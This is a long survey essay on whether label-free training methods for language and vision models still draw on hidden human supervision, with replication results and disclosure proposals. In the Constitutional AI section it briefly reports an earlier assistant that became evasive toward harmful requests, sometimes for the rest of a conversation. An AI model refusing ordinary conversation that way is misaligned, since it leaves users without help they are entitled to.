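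On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule came from the answer key. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the ICM experiments treated two answers to a question as consistent if they had the same label and the same true status, or differed in both. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the rule forced all four to share a label. If the model could tell that one was wrong, or that four different cities can't all be the biggest, it could infer that all four were wrong. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of their results and reran the algorithm on a file stripped of labels, but groupings derived from the labels could have remained in the file. Removing the rule lowered TruthfulQA accuracy only moderately, so leakage can't account for the whole result. But the experiment still used indirect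 supervision, so it fails the "no labels" test even on the view most favourable to it.

The blog task has a milder version of the same problem. Every pair contains one post by a man and one by a woman, so exactly one ordering can be true. Somebody had to know the authors' genders to build the pairs, although the pairing doesn't reveal which post is which.

The settings look better. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels, which they could do without knowing the answers. They chose eight random starting labels after preliminary experiments in which other choices trapped the model or left it near chance. They could hardly have known this without some labelled data.

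These details matter most to someone who holds the view because of scalable oversight. If nobody can label a task, nobody can group its answers by whether they are true or build pairs with exactly one correct answer. GSM8K and Alpaca come closer to that situation, since their rules refer only to the proposed answers and the order of comparison.

### Replications and stress tests

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code and the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the program had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog task, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. They point out that stopping at the peak would be cheating, because a team without labels can't see where the peak is. Other researchers told them of similar difficulties.

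Simpler methods worked well, though. Putting examples with random labels into the prompt recovered 53–93% of the gap between no examples and gold ones, apparently because the examples show the model what the task is. The most effective combination used bootstrapping, which feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples for the next round, and corrected contradictions between rounds. It recovered 83–100% of the gap in prompting and 91–99% in fine-tuning. Another researcher who had been replicating the project also found consistency to be a much larger factor, according to the discussion of the LessWrong post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*. So on these tasks, a base model can do nearly as well with its own labels as with a few thousand gold ones, but the evidence for the specific algorithm is weaker.

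When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly 10 points, while their unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They did not test ICM at that size. Their explanation is that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, whereas the model's own labels only bring out what it has already learned. If that is right, the cost argument has a limit, because free labels replace the first few thousand human labels much better than the next 28,000.

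Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, had more success with ICM itself. They used it to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as the most common answer to a survey question in a given country. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy on questions about countries, against 71.2% for gold labels, and 81.9% against 81.0% on questions about American political groups. Compared with a prompt without examples, ICM raised accuracy a lot for Turkey and Jordan, didn't raise it significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and lowered it for Brazil. For Nigeria, four human labels on the questions where the model was least certain raised accuracy by more than 30 points. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for results like these by proving that coherence is the best way to regularise learning when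 most examples have no labels. Regularising means favouring some solutions over others where the data leave a choice. The proof doesn't guarantee that the most coherent opinion is true, or that the group in question holds it.

Labels can be coherent without being true, which is the main worry for tasks beyond human ability. Canavan and colleagues built datasets to expose this problem. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most of the methods they tried lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When they asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, bootstrapping gave labels that tracked political leaning more closely than fact. On a similar test with offensive comments, bootstrapping followed the instructions,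 while every other method tended to label by toxicity instead. They also trained methods to recognise malicious computer commands from sets of examples in which at least 99% were safe, as would probably be the case with real examples. No unsupervised method scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

These problems don't show up on standard benchmarks because the benchmarks are usually balanced between true and false examples, and truth is their most obvious pattern. Canavan and colleagues warn of "silent" failures, since the tasks that most need a label-free method are the ones where nobody can check whether it worked. Scalable oversight is a good reason to want such methods and to ask whether they can run without labels, but so far it has given much less reason to trust the results.

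Most of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Fabien Roger is an author of the original paper, the replication and the stress tests, and Shi Feng is an author of the original paper and the study of group opinions. If anything, this overlap makes the critical findings more credible, but replication by other researchers would help.

### The five-level ladder

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues published a five-level scheme that generalizes this view. It concerns "how learning is sustained", regardless of who originally created the models, data, tools or environments.

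| Level | What people keep supplying | Typical sources of reward or experience |
|---|---|---|
| L0: per-instance human supervision | A target for every training example | Fresh preferences, answer keys, tests written for one task |
| L1: human-grounded evaluation | Standards that a reusable judge applies to many outputs | Preference-trained reward models, rubrics, language-model judges |
| L2: reward beyond human evaluation | Most of the tasks and environments | The model's confidence, agreement among its answers, the outcome of a game |
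| L3: experience beyond human design | Broad goals, limits and starting conditions | Tasks and environments generated or discovered during training |
| L4: autonomous co-evolution | Intent, safety constraints and independent oversight | An idealised loop in which the model, its rewards and its tasks all adapt together |

The levels apply to sources of supervision, not to whole training pipelines. Ordinary RLHF spans two levels, since the human comparisons are at L0 and the reward model trained on them is at L1. ICM would belong at L2 because its labels come from the model's own predictions while people still supply the tasks.

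The ladder places answer keys at L0, with fresh preferences, because every new problem needs a new answer. Under the narrow form of the view, a team that trains once on a public dataset with answers has no new human work to report, so the key doesn't count. The ladder counts the key because the team would need new answers to continue training.

A judge trained on human preferences is at L1 because it can use one set of human judgements to score any number of new outputs. Agreement among a model's own answers is at L2, even if the model has been through RLHF. Suppose a company tunes a chatbot with a reward model built from a million human comparisons. One team then trains a new model on the reward model's scores, and another trains the chatbot on its own majority answers. The first method is at L1 and the second at L2, although both depend on the same million comparisons and neither team asks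 anybody for a new judgement.

This is hard to reconcile with the rule about sustaining learning. A finished reward model needs no more upkeep than a finished chatbot. The reward model falls at L1 because its developers trained it to reproduce human judgements. Yang and colleagues therefore count the human origins of the judge but not those of the model being trained. One can defend this distinction because a judge's standards directly affect every score, while a starting model's influence is more diffuse. But that defence depends on how human judgement affects the result, not only on who has to keep working.

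Self-trained evaluators illustrate the difficulty, and Yang and colleagues treat them as boundary cases. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, one model writes responses, scores them, and trains on pairs made from its best and worst. In Self-Taught Evaluators, the model generates its own better and worse responses to instructions that people wrote. These methods remove human preferences from part of the process, but many keep a supervised starting model, prompts written by people, or a scoring format that people designed. Yang and colleagues therefore classify each method by the evidence its judgements still depend on. This is sensible, and it requires someone to examine how the evaluator was developed before assigning a level.

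The ladder works well for its intended purpose. It shows what would run out first if a developer tried to train ten times longer, and it separates methods that need an answer for each problem from those that need only the problems. It is a poor guide to whether human preferences shaped a particular result, because moving those preferences from the judge into the starting model can raise a method from L1 to L2.

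### When a shared baseline is enough

Whether the shared-baseline argument works depends on the details of the comparison. Fine-tuning on ICM labels and on gold labels starts from the same Llama base model and uses the same examples. Only the labels differ, so the near-tie on GSM8K is fair evidence that ICM's labels were about as useful as gold ones there.

In the experiments by Mahbub and colleagues, the base version of each model produces the ICM labels. The instruction-tuned version answers the test questions in every condition, whether the labels it is given as examples come from ICM or from surveys. "No human supervision" is accurate for the ICM labels but plainly wrong for the whole system, because people's preferences have shaped the model that gives the answers. The comparison between the ICM and survey labels is still sound.

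The argument fails when a method uses a judge or teacher that its baseline lacks, as the GPT-4o column in the results table shows. Llama 3.1 70B gets about 60% on TruthfulQA without training and 81.9% after fine-tuning on labels from GPT-4o. No person labelled anything for that run, and its starting model had seen no preference data. An author who counted only new labels could report a gain of 22 points without human supervision. But the untrained baseline has no access to GPT-4o, so the measured gain includes the effect of whatever human judgement went into GPT-4o.

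Wen and colleagues, who invented the label-free method ICM, evidently count inherited supervision when it enters through a teacher. They call the comparison with GPT-4o unfair to ICM because GPT-4o has "access to external supervision" through its post-training. They also suggest that human data may limit what GPT-4o can teach, since its labels on Alpaca were about as useful as the crowdworkers'. The same standard applies to ScalePRM, whose developers tuned their model on solutions from an instruction-tuned teacher before reinforcement learning. Only a baseline that has been through the same tuning isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning.

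Using the same starting model for both methods doesn't always make the comparison fair, because a method that draws its labels from the model may depend on it far more than one that gets them from people. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of gold labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and roughly matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one. On the questions about countries, Mahbub and colleagues found that only the largest of six models fully matched gold labels, while the others recovered about half to two-thirds of the gain. With the small OLMo-3-7B, ICM's examples led to worse answers than no examples on three of four datasets. These gaps may reflect pretraining and size more than any human preference. But they mean that a tie between label-free and supervised training is a result about one starting model, so others can rely on it only if the report names that model.

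## The view that every human source should be named

A team can download an instruction-tuned model without paying for the human work behind it, but the team's results may still depend on that work. Some researchers therefore want authors to name every human source behind a result, including those that are free to reuse. The two fullest statements of this view concern other kinds of unsupervised learning. *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning* (Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) examines methods that connect languages without using translations. *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning* (Lao, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examines vision models that learn from unlabelled images.

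### What "no parallel data" left in

Parallel data are texts paired with their translations. Unsupervised cross-lingual learning tries to do without them, using only separate text in each language. One well-known method, published by Conneau and colleagues in 2018, builds a bilingual dictionary this way. For each language, a program turns every word into a vector (a list of numbers), so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. If words relate to each other in much the same way in both languages, the two sets of vectors have similar shapes, and a single matrix W can rotate one onto the other. To find W, the program trains a discriminator, a small network that classifies vectors as, for example, rotated English or real Spanish, and adjusts W to make the two harder to distinguish. Frequent words that are each other's best match then form a small dictionary. From the paired words'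 vectors X and Y, the program computes the rotation W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖, the overall distance between the rotated X vectors and their Y pairs. It can repeat this step with a better dictionary each time.

This procedure uses no translations, but the many words spelled the same in both languages, such as names and numbers, are an easy way to help it. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, dropped the discriminator and used these words as the starting dictionary. The table shows the percentage of test words for which the top-ranked translation was correct.

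| Language pair | Starting from the discriminator | Starting from identical words |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 |
| English–Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 |
| English–Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 |

The identical words hardly matter for Spanish, but without them there is usually no usable dictionary for Estonian, Finnish or Greek. The discriminator did succeed with these three languages in roughly one run in ten, so part of the benefit is reliability. Greek has its own alphabet, but as Artetxe and colleagues point out, texts in different scripts still share numerals, web addresses and some foreign names.

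Other methods compared the spelling of similar words or used a joint vocabulary. Many language models split words into pieces, and a joint vocabulary is a single list of pieces for all languages. A piece that occurs in both English and French therefore links the two languages before training starts. On a strict reading of "unsupervised", the program would have no basis for connecting an "a" in one language with an "a" in another.

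Researchers working on bilingual word vectors called identical words weak supervision and worked hard to avoid using them. Researchers working on unsupervised machine translation used identical words, similar spellings and joint vocabularies, and still called their systems unsupervised. The most likely reason is that the two subfields were trying to eliminate different things. Word-vector researchers had spent years shrinking the bilingual dictionary their methods needed, to as few as 25 word pairs, and a list of identical words is a small dictionary. In machine translation, supervision meant translated sentences, so identical words did not count. Gadetsky and colleagues' defence of uPRM follows the same pattern, since it covered only step labels.

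Artetxe and colleagues accept that any method must assume some structural similarity between languages, since it needs a reason to prefer one matching of words over another. But they count a shared writing system as a separate signal, because writing encodes a language and isn't part of the language itself. They want researchers to state which signals their methods use and to account for those signals when comparing methods. Otherwise, the methods with the strongest assumptions will tend to get the best scores.

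### A strict setting for scientific reasons

The usual argument for unsupervised cross-lingual learning was the practical one that many languages have plenty of text but no translations. Artetxe and colleagues reply that such languages are rare. One collection of parallel text covers 343 languages, with about 100,000 sentences per language pair on average, and a collection of Bible translations covers 837 language varieties. Wikipedia, the usual source of monolingual text, existed in only 307 languages in November 2019, and nearly half of those editions had fewer than 10,000 articles. Anyone who wants the best system for a small language should use whatever translations exist.

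They defend the strict setting on scientific grounds instead. It isn't obvious that anyone could match up two languages from unrelated samples of text, and people would certainly struggle to do it with two languages they didn't know. A setting without any link between the languages shows how much ordinary text can contribute by itself. This scientific aim makes disclosure more important. A few thousand words that are identical in both languages help a team that only wants a working translator, but they spoil an experiment on what can be learned from unrelated texts unless the report mentions them.

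Tuning raises a similar problem, since researchers need some way to tell which settings work. Some tuned their methods using translations from one language pair and tested them on other pairs. Others chose settings with a criterion computed from ordinary text, but they had needed parallel data to check that the criterion worked. Many dictionary benchmarks had no validation set, so Artetxe and colleagues presume that the test set guided development to some extent.

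Their advice is fairly tolerant, because they think it is unrealistic to develop a method with no parallel data at all. They recommend developing on one language pair and evaluating on different ones. Researchers should use an unsupervised criterion for systematic tuning on the target pair, keep the test set unseen, and report how they validated the method. A method tuned systematically on parallel data no longer counts as unsupervised. By this standard, the uPRM researchers' early comparison of joint scores with true error positions is acceptable because they reported it, though a separate dataset would have been cleaner. Choosing checkpoints for a language model raises the same issue.

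### Translations that nobody meant to include

Hidden signals are much harder to list for large language models, because nobody has read their training text. Google's PaLM could translate well although its developers had not deliberately given it translation examples. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found sentences alongside their translations in only 0.34% of the documents or fragments in PaLM's training data. But the corpus had 780 billion tokens, so this came to over 30 million pairs, covering all 44 languages studied.

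They then trained small versions of PaLM without the pairs they had found. A model with a billion parameters lost 7.4 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, which measures overlap with reference translations, when translating from widely used languages into English without examples. A model with eight billion parameters lost about 2 to 3 points in several conditions. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, a 2026 study, removed all bilingual text, which cut the average score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the parallel documents, 10–17% of the bilingual material, raised the score to 20.2, while restoring the passages that switch between languages, 72% of the material, raised it only to 12.4.

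Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, note that the translation skills of language models had led some people to believe that parallel data were no longer necessary. Those people had credited scale with an ability that came partly from translations in the data. But a source can matter more for one result than for another. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compares four models trained on corpora with 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% parallel data and reports little or no difference in how closely the finished models' internal representations of the languages matched. So researchers can use a list of sources to decide what to test, but they need an experiment to find out which source produced a given result.

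### Human choices in unlabelled images

Lao makes the same argument about vision. In contrastive learning, a common way to train on unlabelled images, a program makes altered copies of each image by cropping, flipping or recolouring it. Training gives copies of the same image similar vectors and different images different ones. This works well if each image shows one main object, because two crops will usually show parts of the same thing. In a crowded street scene, two crops may have nothing in common. Photographers tend to put an object in the middle of the frame, and people who build datasets tend to select such pictures. The choice of alterations also reflects human judgement, since flipping a photograph of a cat is harmless but flipping a road sign can reverse its meaning.

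Lao counted paper titles containing the word "unsupervised" from 2013 to 2025 at three leading computer vision conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV. He left out unsupervised domain adaptation, which is a different problem. At CVPR, the share of titles with the word peaked at nearly 4% in 2021 and fell to about 1% by 2025. Lao also used a language model to analyze the full text of all 17,435 CVPR papers from 2015 to 2025. The share of papers on unsupervised or self-supervised learning rose from 10.13% in 2015 to 22.17% in 2021 and fell to 12.85% in 2025, so the decline isn't limited to titles.

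The decline itself is weak evidence about hidden supervision. Lao's explanations for it are only hypotheses: work with weaker assumptions may look uncompetitive, pretraining may have become routine, or users may not care how a model learned. He and his assistants also read all 287 CVPR papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title and checked whether each method relied on a pretrained model from outside the paper's own contribution. That reliance grew steadily. (Measured against these readings, the automatic method for detecting such reliance found 81.8% of the papers that had it, and 91.5% of the papers it flagged did have it.) A few families of pretrained models, including DINO, CLIP and MoCo, made up a large share of the models that papers named. If many methods build on the same few models, a property they all show may come from those models.

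Lao's main experimental evidence comes from DINO, a family of self-supervised vision models. He plots their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, and finds that it rises with more object-centred training images but falls when the images are more generic. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) compared training sets directly, with the same number of training steps for each.

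| Training images | ImageNet-1k (objects) | iNaturalist 2018 (species) | Places205 (types of scene) | ADE20K (parts of scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k | 85.9 | 81.1 | 67.0 | 46.6 |
| 142 million random web images | 83.3 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 48.5 |
| 142 million curated images | 85.8 | 82.3 | 67.6 | 47.7 |

Training on the random web images worked less well for objects and much less well for species, but it worked best for ADE20K, where a model has to label every part of a scene. Curation therefore helps most with the kinds of things that people chose to collect, which is a good reason to say how they chose.

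The subtitle of *DINOv2* includes the phrase "without Supervision", and the model was trained without labels. But most of the curated images were web pictures selected for their resemblance to images in existing datasets, including ImageNet, so the people who chose what went into those datasets also influenced which web images the model saw. Later models can inherit these choices. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) used a DINOv2 model to measure resemblance in similar searches, which supplied about five sixths of its 160.75 million images.

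More varied images don't always lower accuracy on ImageNet. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues trained DINO-style models on two billion web images and got better results on ImageNet than with ImageNet-1k's training images. The web images were also curated, so this doesn't show that curation is unnecessary. In another experiment, they used SmolVLM2, an existing model for images and text, to select images of charts, tables and documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection. Training on these alone raised the score for reading text and charts from 26.8 to 40.4, while a model trained on the full collection with captions scored 36.1. Fan and colleagues write that the model received "zero language supervision". That is true of the training objective, but SmolVLM2 had learned from language, so any human judgement in it entered the training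 in laundered form through the images it selected.

### The harm Lao fears most

Lao lists several risks, such as unfair comparisons and fewer opportunities for researchers without much computing power. His main worry is that authors will credit a new method with a property it inherited from a pretrained model. Suppose someone groups DINO's features into regions, finds that the regions match objects, and reports that the grouping method discovers objects without supervision. DINO's features may already have separated the objects, partly because of the photographs it was trained on.

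Lao deliberately names no papers that make this mistake, so he argues that it causes harm without showing that the harm has happened. The translation experiments are better evidence because they trace an apparently spontaneous ability to specific training data. Readers could make the same mistake about uPRM's gain over its baseline, because much of the skill was already in the starting model.

### The objections Lao answers

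One objection is that all learning involves human choices, so the line between supervised and unsupervised learning is mostly a matter of words. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, gives the fullest version and calls purely unsupervised learning "an illusion". He starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning algorithm classifies unseen examples better than any other when averaged over all possible data distributions. Every useful algorithm therefore needs prior knowledge, which he counts as supervision. Odaibo (2019), in *Is 'Unsupervised Learning' a Misconceived Term?*, argues that the data themselves supervise a method that has no labels, and proposes distinguishing internal from external supervision instead. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, found that versions of several standard methods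 performed about as well when trained without access to the target values.

Lao agrees that learning needs assumptions and replies that this makes it more important to state them. The reply is sound, and Hernandez-Garcia would probably accept it, since he asks for a rigorous taxonomy himself. But it leaves standing the idea that an assumption is a kind of supervision. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, give a good reason to keep the two apart. They studied methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's size and its brightness. Suppose two independent factors z₁ and z₂ each follow a standard normal distribution, and define

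u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) ÷ √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) ÷ √2.

Then u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal, so they explain the images equally well, although each mixes size with brightness. No number of unlabelled images can show which pair is real. Locatello and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for any independent factors with a probability density, so a method needs assumptions about both the model and the data.

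The researchers then trained more than 12,000 models with six methods whose built-in assumptions favour separate factors. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Although every model had the required kind of assumptions, the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without labels. Calling both the assumptions and the labels "supervision" would hide a difference that determines whether anyone can use the methods without labels.

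Another objection is that people should exploit useful regularities, such as the centred objects in web photographs. Lao agrees and asks only that authors say when they do, which doesn't stop them from using the regularity. Naming the source can also make the method more useful to others. For example, anyone who knows that Fan and colleagues' best chart reader learned only from charts and documents will expect it to be weaker elsewhere, and its score on general questions was 2.1 points lower.

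Some people think a method's performance matters more than the source of its results. Lao replies that nobody can predict where a method will fail without knowing its assumptions. The dictionary results support him, since nobody could have predicted the 0% on Estonian from the 81.89% on Spanish. Still, someone who can test a method on their own task may reasonably ignore its history. Lao's argument is strongest where nobody can run such a test, as in scalable oversight.

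The last objection is that a focus on assumptions will fragment the field or complicate evaluation. Lao believes clarity will instead help different approaches coexist, but he gives no evidence, and this is his weakest reply. The field already has a confusing number of names. Hernandez-Garcia recalls that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke of "predictive learning" in 2016 and "self-supervised learning" in 2019 for similar ideas. More categories could easily make this worse. However, Lao proposes a short disclosure checklist, which avoids most of the problem because it describes a method without giving it a new name.

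### If everything counts, nothing is unsupervised

The hardest problem for this view is that if every human choice counts as supervision, no method is unsupervised. Lao partly avoids this by keeping the ordinary definition, under which a method without labels is unsupervised. He rejects the inference from "unsupervised" to "no human supervision". In the abstract on the conference website, he accuses the field of conflating "label-free learning with human-free learning". But he counts a photographer's decision to centre an object as human supervision, which makes "no human supervision" as uninformative as it becomes when pretraining text counts.

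An author who names every human source without ranking them doesn't have to decide whether those sources add up to supervision. The author can report, for example, that a method used no labels but did use a DINO model and cropped photographs. This works in the body of a paper but is less helpful in a title or an abstract, where the author has room for only a few words and must decide which sources to mention. The list also has no natural end, since people chose the model's architecture and the problem as well.

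In practice, both papers rank sources. Artetxe and colleagues order their signals roughly by how much linguistic knowledge each involves, and treat a shared script differently from shared structure. Lao wants reviewers to give more credit for relaxing assumptions, so they would have to judge which assumptions are weaker.

A sensible ranking of human sources would start with how closely each one resembles the input that the author claims to have avoided. For a claim to have learned translation without parallel data, translated sentences in the training text come first, words that are identical across languages come well below them, and the general similarity of human languages comes last. PaLM's training text undermines such a claim because it contained translations, not merely because people wrote it. Resemblance is only a guide to what to check, since parallel data turned out to matter a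 great deal for translation and very little for shared representations. But it keeps the list manageable and leaves "without parallel data" as a claim that can be true or false.

### From images to language models

Much of Lao's argument applies directly to language models. Label-free methods for them also start from pretrained models that other people made, and authors can easily mistake an inherited skill for a new one. People's earlier judgements also helped to select both uPRM's training solutions and DINOv2's curated images, even though the new training ignored the labels.

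Preference labels assess a model's own outputs, whereas someone who adds a photograph of a tiger to a dataset only decides that it is worth including. *DINOv2* compares training sets, which shows the effect of changing the images but not how much a label-free method gains from a starting model that has been through RLHF. It would also be misleading to list preference labels and photographers' habits as if they were equally important. The list should start with the preference training of the starting model if the method is said to replace human preferences, or with the answer-checked solutions used in instruction tuning if it is said to replace answer keys.

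Language researchers have a practical advantage because they can often swap an instruction-tuned model for its base version without training anything from scratch. This removes the official preference training but not any similar material in the pretraining text.

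## Whether judges and teachers pass on human preferences

Suppose a company pays people to compare answers, tunes a judge on their choices and releases the judge. Another team uses it to label training data and reports that it needed no human preferences. Whether readers accept that report will depend on whether they count only new human work or want every human source named. But the company's comparisons deserve a prominent mention only if they affected the new model, which researchers can partly test.

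### What gets through a judge

Suppose a company trains a judge on 10,000 human comparisons, each a choice between two answers, and a team then has the judge label 60,000 new pairs. The team uses no new human labels, but the old choices still affect the judge's labels through its weights.

Information theory limits how much can get through. Let C be the human choices, W the judge's weights and L the new labels. The mutual information I(C; L) is the number of bits of uncertainty about C that someone would lose by seeing L. If C can affect L only by way of W, then

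I(C; L) ≤ I(C; W) ≤ 10,000 bits.

Processing a signal can't add information about its source (the data-processing inequality), and a choice between two options carries at most one bit. The labels can therefore carry at most 10,000 bits about the old choices, however many pairs are labelled. A student trained on the labels can't learn more about those choices than the labels contain, unless it has another source of information about them, such as a starting model tuned on the same comparisons.

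The real figure is probably much lower, because people's choices are partly predictable. If someone who knew only the untuned judge could predict each choice with 90% confidence, each choice would add about 0.47 bits, and the ceiling would fall to about 4,700 bits. Even a few bits can have a large effect, though. If the comparisons taught the judge only to favour long answers over short ones, that would be a single bit, and it could decide thousands of labels.

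A judge may also agree with people because its pretraining text contains plenty of human opinion about what makes a good answer, rather than because it learned from their comparisons. Suppose the tuned judge agrees with people on 80% of new pairs and the same model agreed on 70% before preference tuning (both figures are invented). Then 48,000 of the 60,000 labels match what people would have chosen, but 42,000 would have matched without the tuning. To find that second number, researchers have to use the same model as a judge before its preference tuning, because a different untuned model may also differ in size and pretraining.

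### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that popularised AI feedback, set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. An existing assistant answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each reply in light of a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers finetuned a pretrained model on the rewrites and used it to generate pairs of new replies. A feedback model then compared the replies in each pair under a principle, such as choosing the one a wise and ethical person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigned to the two replies became the harm labels.

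The abstract of "Constitutional AI" describes a list of principles as the "only human oversight". That is roughly true of the training for harmlessness, but not of the assistant as a whole. The reward model was trained on 182,831 comparisons made by the feedback model and 135,296 (43% of the total) made by people, who judged which replies were more helpful. The assistant that wrote the critiques and rewrites had also been through RLHF for helpfulness. The body of the paper explains all of this and calls the reward model a human/AI hybrid.

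In the main experiments, the harm labels came from a pretrained model with no RLHF. The human judgement behind them came chiefly from 16 principles and a few worked examples, not human comparisons, so the supervision was indirect. The researchers used the RLHF assistant as the feedback model only in a variant where the model reasoned before choosing, because the assistant reasoned better. Some laundered supervision remained in the replies being compared, because the model that wrote them had learned from the RLHF assistant's rewrites.

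Bai and colleagues tested whether pretrained models could judge replies, using 438 pairs that the researchers had written and ranked themselves. Reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons did better than pretrained models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and the researchers expected pretrained judges with more than 52 billion parameters to be competitive. The two kinds of judge also gave their answers differently, so the test doesn't quite isolate the effect of training on human comparisons. It does suggest that a large model can often agree with people without having learned from their comparisons.

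The paper also describes a preference that crowdworkers clearly did pass on. In an earlier project, they had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant trained on their choices became evasive, sometimes for the rest of a conversation. The assistant trained with the principles was almost never evasive, so replacing the crowdworkers changed the standard by which replies were judged.

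### Zephyr and the graders it shared

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, report that their 7-billion-parameter chat model "requires no human annotation". They first trained the base model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 had scored for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer was labelled as preferred and one of the other three, chosen at random, as rejected. Their results table lists both GPT models as trained with RLHF. This is laundered supervision in its plainest form, although the researchers are open about using teacher models and call both training steps "distilled".

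An early version of the model picked up its teacher's habit of beginning answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team filtered such replies out of the dialogues, but this kind of filter removes only the habits that someone notices. The habit seems to have come from the teacher's own tuning, though nobody traced it.

GPT-4 also graded the finished model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. It gave Zephyr 7.34 out of 10, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a much larger model whose developers had collected a great deal of human feedback. Part of that lead may reflect how well Zephyr had learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained students on data from several large models, had the same models judge the students, and found that judges tended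 to give higher scores to the students trained on their own data. The bias can also appear when the judge and the teacher are different models from the same family. When one model supplies both the training preferences and the test scores, a high score is weak evidence that people would like the result.

### Evaluators that teach themselves

A team can avoid an outside judge by having a model generate its own training data for judging. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues did this in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), with "no human annotated preferences" in the training loop. For each of 20,582 requests that people had written to chatbots, a model wrote a normal answer. It then altered the request slightly and wrote a good answer to the altered version, which should be a poor answer to the original. The evaluator compared the two answers up to 15 times, explaining its reasoning each time, and the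 program kept one explanation that reached the intended verdict. The researchers trained the evaluator on these explanations and repeated the process with the improved version.

The judge's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers. The same starting model reached at most 87.0% when trained repeatedly on HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset of about 10,000 examples, so the constructed labels were about as useful as the human ones for this starting model.

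That model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and another instruction-tuned model, Mixtral, wrote the answer pairs and the first round of judgements. Wang and colleagues list among their limitations that the method needs a model "already reasonably aligned to human (or legal/policy) preferences". Their results fit that description. On MT-Bench, where they measured agreement with human verdicts directly, the starting model already scored 77.8%, and five rounds of training raised this to only 78.9%. Most of the improvement on RewardBench came from safety and from hard chat questions, in which a poor answer can easily look like a good one. The training seems to have made the evaluator better at catching such answers.

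Some later methods, such as Meta-Rewarding (described in Yang and colleagues' survey), also have a model compare its own judgements and learn from the better ones. This can make the model a more consistent judge, but it doesn't remove the preferences it began with.

### Judges without preference tuning

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) avoids preference-tuned judges. A base LLaMA model, with no instruction tuning or RLHF, answered each prompt twice, once with a note describing the reply as harmless, for example, and once with a note describing it as harmful. The program automatically marked the first answer as preferred, without any model comparing the two. The standard came from the notes, which the researchers wrote using 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness and one pair for helpfulness.

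Human raters preferred the RLCD assistant to untuned LLaMA, by 5.44 to 3.56 for harmlessness and 6.52 to 2.48 for helpfulness, on a scale where the two scores sum to 9. They also compared it with an assistant trained on labels from a base LLaMA judge, as in Constitutional AI. RLCD won on harmlessness by 5.62 to 3.38 when the judge had 7 billion parameters, but only by 4.71 to 4.29 when it had 30 billion, which suggests that much of a judge's skill comes from size and pretraining. RLCD still used some human input, since its prompts came from dialogues in an earlier Anthropic project on human feedback. But its claim to do without human feedback is much better supported than Zephyr's similar-sounding claim.

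Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, use a base model as the judge. After the model in training writes a solution, an evaluator reads it along with a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the log-probability of "Yes". With several evaluators j and questions k, the reward is

r = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ log pⱼₖ,

where pⱼₖ is the probability that evaluator j gives the desired answer to question k, and the researchers choose the weights v and w. By default, the evaluator is the model in training, Qwen3-4B-Base. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of a run that used the answer key.

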